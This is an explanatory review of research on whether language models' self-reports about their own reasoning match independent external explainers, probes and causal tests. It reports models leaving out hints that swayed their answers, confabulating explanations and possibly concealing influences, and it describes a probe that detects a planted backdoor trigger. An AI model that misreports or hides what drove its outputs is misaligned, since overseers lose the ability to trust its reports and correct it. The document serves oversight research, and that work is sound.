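# Checking AI Self-Reports Against Independent External Explainers

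## Self-reports, external explainers and why overseers compare them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce answers without showing how they reached them. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer can ask it. The reply is a self-report, a statement by a model about its own behaviour, reasons or internal states. Researchers can also study the model from outside by reading its internal computations, changing its input and seeing how its output changes, or having another model explain it. People who oversee AI systems compare self-reports with these outside explanations because a fluent self-report can be wrong, and the outside explanations contain errors too.

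In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test set, and added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: A", to the end. If the target model (the model under examination) answers A, an overseer can ask it whether the hint mattered, and can also delete the hint and run the model again. If the answer changes to C, the hint mattered, and if it stays at A, the model would have chosen A anyway.

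Li and colleagues arranged the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict what would happen without the hint. Before any special training, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. It named the right answer 96.4% of the time when the hint had made no difference and 10.3% of the time when it had, roughly what it would score by habitually replying "no change".

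A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, rerun the model four times without the cue. If the model gave the suggested answer with the cue present, they call the cue influential when that answer appears in at most one of the four reruns, and non-influential when it appears in three or four. They don't score cases where it appears in two. Their test measures whether the answer depends on the cue, so a cue that only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, even if the model used it in its computation.

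### Four sources of evidence

| Source | What it offers in the hint case | Access needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model's own statement about whether the hint mattered | Chat | One more question |
| External explainer | An outside tool's or model's account of whether the hint mattered | The transcript, or the model's activations | Often a training run first, then little per case |
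| Causal intervention | Whether this answer changes when the hint goes | Chat to edit the input, weights to edit activations | One or more reruns for every item tested |
| Behavioural test | How often the model follows hints in general | Chat | Hundreds or thousands of runs |

Weights are the fixed numbers a model acquires in training. Activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, for each piece of text it processes. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and record its activations, but someone who can only use it through a chat window can do neither.

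An external explainer can be as simple as a second model that reads the question, the hint and the answer and gives an opinion. Other explainers work from activations. Activation verbalisers turn activations into sentences. A probe is a small classifier trained to read only one property from them. The simplest probe is a direction *v* in activation space, and its score for an activation *h* is the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, which is large when *h* points the same way as *v*.

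*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a planted bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switched on. They averaged the model's activations on prompts in which the assistant says yes to a question about doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for prompts in which it says no, and used the difference as the probe's direction. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

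AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three ordinary ones score 5, 2 and 1, the detector ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.89. AUROC measures only ranking, so someone still has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm, and that choice affects the number of false alarms.

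Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe for "this prompt contains a hint" would probably succeed on every hinted question, including the ones where the hint had no effect.

Researchers use causal interventions because of that gap. Deleting the hint changes the input, while activation patching changes the model's internal activations. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces the activations at one position with those from "Rome is the capital of", and checks whether the output moves from France to Italy. Even deleting parts of the input took Zhou and colleagues eight extra generations per answer when a prompt held two candidate influences, and influences that matter only in combination would need more. An overseer also can't always remove an item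 and leave the task intact. A user's suggestion is easy to remove, but a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a tool's output halfway through a long job is not.

A behavioural test measures a model's general tendencies without examining its internals. The overseer attaches hints to several hundred questions and counts how often the model follows them. This count may be a poor guide to any single answer. Deleting one hint from one question also requires no access to the internals, but it tests the hint's effect on that particular answer.

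Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a modest set of examples, adjusting its weights so that its outputs move closer to the desired ones. It can produce either kind of explainer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the results of real deletions. When the explainer starts as a copy of the target model, its statements are self-reports only in a loose sense, because training has changed the copy but not the original.

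### Why the model's word is not enough

MYCIN, a rule-based medical expert system of the 1970s, could explain itself by displaying the rule it had just executed, but a language model has no such rule to display. Barez and colleagues point out that a language model's training rewards fluent, knowledgeable text, so its explanations may repeat the way people usually explain such answers, regardless of what the model computed. Rewards for helpfulness can make this worse, because a convincing explanation seems more helpful than "I don't know".

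Evidence of this goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they planted biasing features in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

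Developers then began to train models specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether this longer reasoning was more candid. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

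Young repeated the exercise on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't apply to every model. Such figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models to end their final answer, the part the user sees, with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. When a user's suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the eleven credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases; Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10%. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71%, but also did so in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Crediting a suggestion almost regardless of its effect is about as uninformative as never crediting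 it.

### Subjects and observers

Psychologists found the same problem in people half a century ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

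In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named an example of a product, such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words ("Tide" for detergent) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs unprompted. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

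These stories are better known, but an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows is more useful for AI because it had a control group. Subjects read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and reported how much each fact had influenced them. The control group, observers who had never seen the file, guessed the same effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the subjects' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' were about as poor. Subjects and observers agreed closely throughout, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99.

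Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what influences people. They proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. The intelligence reports were highly accurate, and an overseer could have used them, but they fail this test because a stranger could have supplied them too.

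Tests on language models use the same design, with a second model as the observer. If a model explains itself more accurately than an outside explainer with comparable data and resources, researchers say it has privileged access. The results so far conflict. Li and colleagues found such an advantage, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none in a different task.

The human result also calls for caution. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that similarity between subjects' and observers' reports is confounded evidence for a lack of access. This objection has force because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues,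 in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people described how they had chosen between options such as homes more accurately than observers did. However, the observers also did well, and the choosers may have drawn on memories of past choices instead of looking inward, so the comparison measures the choosers' advantage without identifying its source.

### Not knowing and not saying

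A shopper who denies that position affected their choice may have been unaware of the effect, or may have suspected it and been too embarrassed to say so. The interviewer can't tell which from the denial alone. A model's self-report can likewise be wrong because the model can't detect what influenced its output or because it doesn't disclose what it detects.

In philosophy, on the definition that *Stranger than Fiction* adopts, a person confabulates when they don't know the answer to a question but offer one anyway, with no intention to deceive. For models, the word means a fluent, plausible explanation that does not match what the model computed. Barez and colleagues treat strategic misreporting separately: a model might tell users what they want to hear, or conceal an aim that its developers would correct. In an intermediate case, the model has the information but leaves it out because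 nothing in its training encouraged it to mention such things.

Some evidence suggests that models often have more information about what influenced their answers than they disclose. Young's keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts, against 28.6% of the answer texts. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to admit in its reasoning when a cue had influenced it. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential cues, where 0.50 is chance. The model reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer shown to the user.

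Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried to separate the two failures. Eleven models saw questions with misleading hints and mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they confirmed noticing one in about 99% of trials. He concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models could still reread the hint in the conversation. A yes shows that a model could find the hint when asked, but is weak evidence that it knew how the hint had affected its answer. In many of the trials where the model didn't mention the hint, it had also ignored it, so there was no influence to report. And when Mehta instructed models to look out for hints, they reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none, much as the students agreed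 too readily about word pairs.

An overseer's next step depends on whether a model's self-report is wrong because of ignorance or concealment. Training can sometimes fix ignorance. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on the results of real deletions, its share of fully correct predictions about the hint rose from 8.9% to 83.4%. Concealment is harder to fix, because a model that reports accurately on harmless hints may still misreport when it has something to gain. Some evidence suggests that candour already depends on the subject. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

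Privileged access, where it exists, mainly addresses the problem of ignorance. A model with such access could report things about itself that outsiders with similar resources would miss, but it might not report them when it matters. Overseers therefore still have to decide how much to rely on a model's self-reports, even when it explains itself better than outsiders do.

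## What privileged access means and what the experiments found

Privileged access is defined by comparing a model with an outsider, so any finding about it depends on who the outsider is and what information it may use. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the comparison that much of the later work follows. They fine-tuned a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, then fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. Both models had the same evidence, so if the first model still predicted itself better, the extra accuracy had to come from something the training data didn't contain.

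Every model they tested predicted itself better than the outsiders did. GPT-4o and Llama 70B each served as both self-predictor and outsider, so a difference in general ability can't easily explain the result. Later researchers kept the basic idea but changed the questions, the training and the outsider, and some found no advantage.

### Four definitions and a case that divides them

Li and colleagues define privileged access by comparing trained explainers. They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. In her own essay, *Introspective Interpretability*, first author Belinda Li (2026) adds that both sides must have equivalent resources, in training and when they produce the explanation, and that the outsider must have access to the target model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise, a model could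 appear to have inside knowledge by running itself several times and reading the results, even though an outsider who ran it just as often would learn the same things.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as learning about one's internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to a looser definition by Comsa and Shanahan, which requires only that a report be accurate and partly caused by the internal state it describes. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person's report of a fever meets the looser definition, since it is accurate and the fever helped cause it, even though anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

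*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that introspection requires privileged access but argues that this isn't enough. A language model uses its own activations for everything it does, including labelling a film review as negative, which nobody calls introspection. The paper also requires second-order representation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal states, such as that an answer was a guess. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect tampering reliably without self-monitoring in the intended sense.

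These definitions give different results for Li and colleagues' hint questions. After training, Qwen3-8B answered 83.4% of them correctly, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen. But someone who deletes the hint and reruns the original Qwen gets the right answer every time, because Li and colleagues produced their answer key that way. The rerun takes one pass over a slightly shorter prompt, so it uses no more computation than asking the trained copy.

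| Definition | The outsider to beat | Does Qwen have privileged access to the hint's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Another model trained on the same explanations | Yes |
| Belinda Li | Another model with equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs | Yes if the outsider only has records, no if it may run Qwen |
| Song and colleagues | Any process of equal or lower computational cost | No, because the rerun is better and costs no more |
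| Singh and colleagues | Any method that sees only the input | Possibly, but that wouldn't establish introspection |

Song and colleagues' definition is closest to an overseer's practical problem, since a self-report adds little when a check using the same resources is more reliable. However, it's almost impossible to show that a model meets the definition, because nobody can try every process an outsider might use. Comparing two trained models at least produces a definite score, but the score only shows that the self-reporting model did better than that particular alternative. Song and colleagues also compared models with other models in their own experiment.

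### Training a model to explain itself

The hint experiment was one of three that Li and colleagues ran. In each, an existing interpretability method *T* answers a question *q* about the target model *M*, and the explainer learns to give the same answer without using the method. Training minimises

*L* = −E[log *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)],

where *p* is the probability that the explainer assigns to the method's answer and E is the average over questions. The loss falls as the explainer makes those answers more likely.

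In one kind of question, the explainer has to describe what a direction in the target's activation space represents. If a direction scores highly on the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of recurring directions, called features. They took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, and inserted each direction into the explainer where the numbers for a word would normally go. The database descriptions are machine-written and often poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's answers that an automatic judge had scored at zero, and found that about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% were due to bad database descriptions.

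Another kind concerns activation patching, as in the swap between Paris and Rome. Li and colleagues patched one word position and one block of layers at a time, and recorded whether the target's top answer changed and what it became. They balanced cases where the answer changed against cases where it didn't, so that an explainer couldn't score well just by learning that patches in certain places always change the answer. The explainer received the text, the location and the inserted activations. The last kind is input ablation, which here means deleting the hint.

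For these last two tasks, exact match is the percentage of cases in which the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Task | Target model | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained on the same data | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) | 3.2 |
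| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1 |

Each model explains itself better than the other model does, so Qwen's advantage doesn't come simply from being the better explainer. The size of the advantage varies a lot. On the hint questions, it is 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama.

Some of this advantage has little to do with reading activations. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the patching task without showing it the inserted activations. Its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama scored with the activations. The copy presumably kept this lead because it processes the sentence much as the target does. The hint task allows the same shortcut. The explainers read the question and the hint, but saw neither the target's activations nor its answer. A copy of Qwen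 can do well by working out what it would answer itself, while Llama has to learn how Qwen's answers differ from its own.

The feature descriptions support this reading. Li and colleagues trained five models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how closely each model's activations matched Llama's on the same text. They scored the feature descriptions against the database. They scored the descriptions of whole activations by how well a simulator model could use them to predict the real activations.

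| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to the target's activations | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

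The explainers most similar to the target generally did best, and the predecessor did as well as the target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its chat version scored 57.1 on features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that the chat version's extra abilities outweighed its slight mismatch with the target. A closely related model can therefore share what they call privileged access, and sometimes use it better than the target does.

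Another model can also gain part of the target's privileged access. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the target but scored only 12.6 on whole activations when it had to learn to read them from scratch. When Li and colleagues started it with a pretrained mapping from the target's activations to its own, its score rose to 33.8, still well below the target's 49.7.

The advantage was greatest when training data was scarce. Trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. This matters because feature descriptions take a lot of resources to produce. Li and colleagues present trained self-explanation as a quick complement to slower interpretability methods, and say that researchers must still use those methods to validate it in high-stakes settings.

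They also acknowledge that the "self" in these experiments is only a fine-tuned copy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies what happens as the copy drifts from the original. The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the fixed answers in its training data, although nothing in training rewarded it for following the drift. The paper presents this as a different and potentially stronger version of privileged access. This is a drawback for an overseer who wants to know about the original, because the explanations may follow the copy instead.

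### Explanations that help an outsider predict

Most people who ask a chatbot to explain itself haven't trained it to do so. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations help someone else predict the model's answers. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees the judgement and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

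If *A* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *B* its accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has a gain of 30%, and a negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, each pair was two real records that differed in at most two features. Across 18 models and five predictors, self-explanations produced gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

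Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They compared the top three models in each of five families, using predictors from outside both the explained model's family and the replacement's. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.0 for Qwen 3, 2.7 for Gemini 3, 2.3 for Claude 4.5 and 1.7 for Gemma 3. None of the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

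These differences are small. Explanations from other model families produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, and self-explanations produced gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. Some of the lead may also come from models rereading their own written reasoning, which models from other families never saw. Mayne and colleagues point to Gemma 3 as a control because it doesn't produce such reasoning. It still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five.

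Unlike the outsiders in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the outsiders in this one had no training on the target's behaviour. Each had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, rather than trying to explain the target. Two doctors can make the same diagnosis while giving different weight to the patient's age, and each one's explanation will then be a better guide to that doctor's next diagnosis. The result shows that a model's explanations carry some information specific to that model, but it doesn't show that an outsider who had studied the model would have missed this information.

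Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures, but when the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men.

### Experiments that found no advantage

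Song and colleagues reused a question from Comsa and Shanahan, who had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Comsa and Shanahan counted an apparently correct answer as a simple kind of introspection.

Song and colleagues suspected that the model was just guessing its temperature from the sentence it had written. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, each model also judged the temperature behind other models' sentences, given the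 prompt and the text. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did no better than chance at either.

This is good evidence that a model can produce a plausible self-report by reading its own text. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature takes effect only after the network has given every candidate word a score. The software then uses the temperature to decide how randomly to pick among the words. The activations reflect the setting only through words already picked, so the models had little internal information about it to access.

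An earlier study from the same group doesn't have this problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the sentence probabilities the models actually compute. Even so, a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that some of the models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

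*Would this change your answer?* challenges Li and colleagues most directly. It used the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Models had to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit to a prompt would change a given behaviour. The questions came from an automated search for odd behaviour in real conversations, followed by tests of which edits changed that behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

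For each target, the experimenters trained both Llama and Qwen on the same 23,944 examples about that target and tested them on roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new ones. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. All four trained models approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the transcript without training on either target.

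The paper offers two possible explanations and does not choose between them. The first is that privileged access may be fragile. Binder and colleagues also found no privileged access when they asked about hints, using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The second is that both models may first have to learn the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are so varied. Inside knowledge may help only after that. Li and colleagues' results on feature descriptions give some reason to doubt the second explanation, since the advantage was largest with very little data, but describing a feature is a very different task.

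The results may also depend on how much of the target's response the outsider could see. In Li and colleagues' hint experiment, Llama had no access to Qwen's working or its answers, which were only single letters. In the later experiment, both models read the target's full response. A long response may reveal most of what a reader could learn about its causes, leaving the insider little to add. Opus's strong result from the transcript alone fits this explanation. Testing it would require keeping the questions fixed and varying how much of the response the outsider sees.

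Drift in the trained copy is a less likely cause. The experimenters repeated Qwen's training with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost identical to the original model's, but its predictions did not improve.

### Injected concepts

A researcher can also add a concept that appears nowhere in the text to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices, which doesn't require comparing two explainers. Lindsey (2025) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To represent a concept such as "bread", he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar prompts about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations at one layer while telling the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one.

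A correct answer had to report the injection before naming the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which counts against a general bias toward yes. Random directions worked less well than real concepts, prompting a report in 9 of 100 trials even when injected at a greater strength. The model could also copy a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected over the same words, so the injection wasn't simply acting as extra text.

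In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended and confabulated a reason for having thought of bread. Its yes-or-no answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state.

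Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, draws on internal information rather than the model's output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. He says his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. The ability depends on the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

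These experiments compare the model with an observer who sees only the text and so has no way to detect the concept. An outsider with access to the activations would be much harder to outperform. With a probe for the concept, they could probably detect it in far more than 20% of trials using very little computation, and the model would then not have privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition.

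### Two controls

Singh and colleagues tested Lindsey's conclusion and also examined another kind of experiment, in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In one such study, Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels. The label depended on where the model's activations for the sentence fell along a particular direction. Llama learned from these examples to label new sentences, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

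To check whether the sentences alone were enough, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before Llama's layers process it, and these classifiers matched or beat Llama. The researchers then chose an arbitrary direction in the activations that did not correspond to the sentences' meaning. A model that could read its own activations might still have learned the labels from this direction, but Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

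They found the same thing in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the labels reflected how strongly a model favored a fact, such as the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Models had scored between 0.42 and 0.54 when predicting these labels. A classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.50 and 0.57. The classifier is comparable to the observers who matched people's self-reports without seeing the job application.

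As a control for concept injection, Singh and colleagues left the model's activations alone and used a prompt. It told the model, in effect, that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. If a model can tell that someone has tampered with its activations, it should not report tampering here.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was strange. Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and too often answered that its activations had been tampered with. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also came close to Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

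The models may therefore have been reporting that something was unusual without being able to identify what kind of thing it was. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations, so the question remains open for Claude. Lindsey's experiment with copied sentences suggests that Claude can distinguish an injected concept from the text in at least some conditions. Singh and colleagues accept that models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, but say that even this would not demonstrate second-order representation.

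According to Singh and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models notice an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. Its experimenters altered components inside a model and found that some affected whether it reported an injection, while others affected where it located the injection. On this view, detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection rather than evidence against it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) is more cautious, treating detection without identification as evidence only that a model is sensitive to disturbance.

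### When the advantage appears

Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable. The experiments give some idea of those conditions.

A model's advantage depends partly on the type of question. The advantage is clearest when the model can answer by doing something it would do anyway, such as working out its own answer to an exam question or continuing a sentence about Paris. It has no advantage in reporting its sampling temperature, which its network never computes. Other factors must matter too, because Li and colleagues found an advantage on questions about hints, while Binder and colleagues, using different models, did not.

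Whether an explainer has been trained usually matters more than whether it is the model being explained. Without training, Qwen correctly predicted the effects of patching in 5.0% of cases, while a trained outsider did so in 54.1%. An overseer who asks an off-the-shelf model about its internals should therefore expect worse answers than a trained outsider would give. Mayne and colleagues found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves without special training, but it was small, and the outsiders had no training on the target either. Lindsey's results also depended on training. None of the base models he tested, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, had a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

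The advantage also tends to shrink when the outsider is better equipped. A model with similar activations can match the target at describing the target's features, and a dissimilar model can close part of the gap with a translation between the two sets of activations. Two models that both read the target's full response predicted its behaviour equally well. An outsider who can rerun the target without the hint can check whether the hint changed the answer without relying on an explanation.

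## What an accuracy advantage justifies and what it does not

Suppose a model does explain itself better than outsiders can. Overseers might then conclude that they can rely on what it tells them. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model explains itself more accurately than outsiders do on questions whose answers someone can check.
2. A report that is more accurate than an outsider's is accurate enough to act on.
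3. The accuracy carries over to the questions overseers care about, most of which nobody can check.
4. The model has no reason to misreport and no trained tendency to do so.

Experiments on privileged access test premise 1 and support it for some models and some questions. The other three premises need separate evidence.

### The case for relying on self-reports

Belinda Li makes the fullest case for self-explanation, and she starts from the success of ChatGPT. Most of its technology was years old when it launched, and it became popular because anyone could use its chat window for almost anything. Interpretability tools have grown more powerful, but they still answer a narrow range of questions, mostly about models far smaller than those in commercial use, and ordinary users can't run them. Li would rather train the model to answer questions about itself.

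Her example is a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The user could ask what the diagnosis was based on, and a model trained to report accurately might reply that the user's suggestion had influenced it. The user needs no expertise or access to the weights to do this. She also worries that a separate tool might contradict the chatbot and undermine the user's trust in it, but for an overseer that contradiction is useful information.

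Her efficiency argument has the most experimental support. An outside explainer has access only to the parts of the target it is given, and it must learn the target's representations before it can describe them. The target already uses those representations to process language. Li and colleagues compared their self-explaining Llama with a look-up method that finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its description. Llama did about as well with 0.8% of the data. When descriptions take a lot of work to produce, a self-report may be the only practical explanation.

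She also expects self-explanation to generalize. A probe detects a single property, but a model that can reason and has learned several kinds of self-explanation might combine them to answer questions it wasn't trained on. Training could also change the mechanisms themselves, pushing models towards ones they can describe. A user could then tell the diagnostic model to ignore the patient's gender and expect it to comply.

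These last benefits are mostly predictions, and Belinda Li lists generalisation across tasks among the open problems. Part of her case, that introspective methods beat outside ones, is true by definition, because she calls a model introspective only if it beats outsiders with equal resources. Researchers still have to find out which models are introspective, and about what.

She concedes that tools for examining mechanisms are still needed to supervise and evaluate self-explanations. Li and colleagues, who like her are leading advocates of self-explanation, require validation by such tools in high-stakes settings. They also warn that better self-explanations could tempt people to build oversight that relies too heavily on them, and that a model that understands itself better might also be better at deceiving.

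### Better than outsiders and still often wrong

Whether to act on a report depends on how often such reports are right. If acting on a true report brings a benefit *B* and acting on a false one costs *C*, then acting pays on average only when the report is right with probability above

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

When a false report does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for relying on reports is 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues' trained copy of Qwen beat Llama by ten points on activation patching but still got more than a third of the questions wrong, so both explainers would fall well below that threshold.

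Claude Opus 4.1's success rate on injected concepts is lower still, at about 20%. Lindsey writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the rest of a successful reply may be confabulated. A correct main point therefore doesn't guarantee that the details of a report are accurate.

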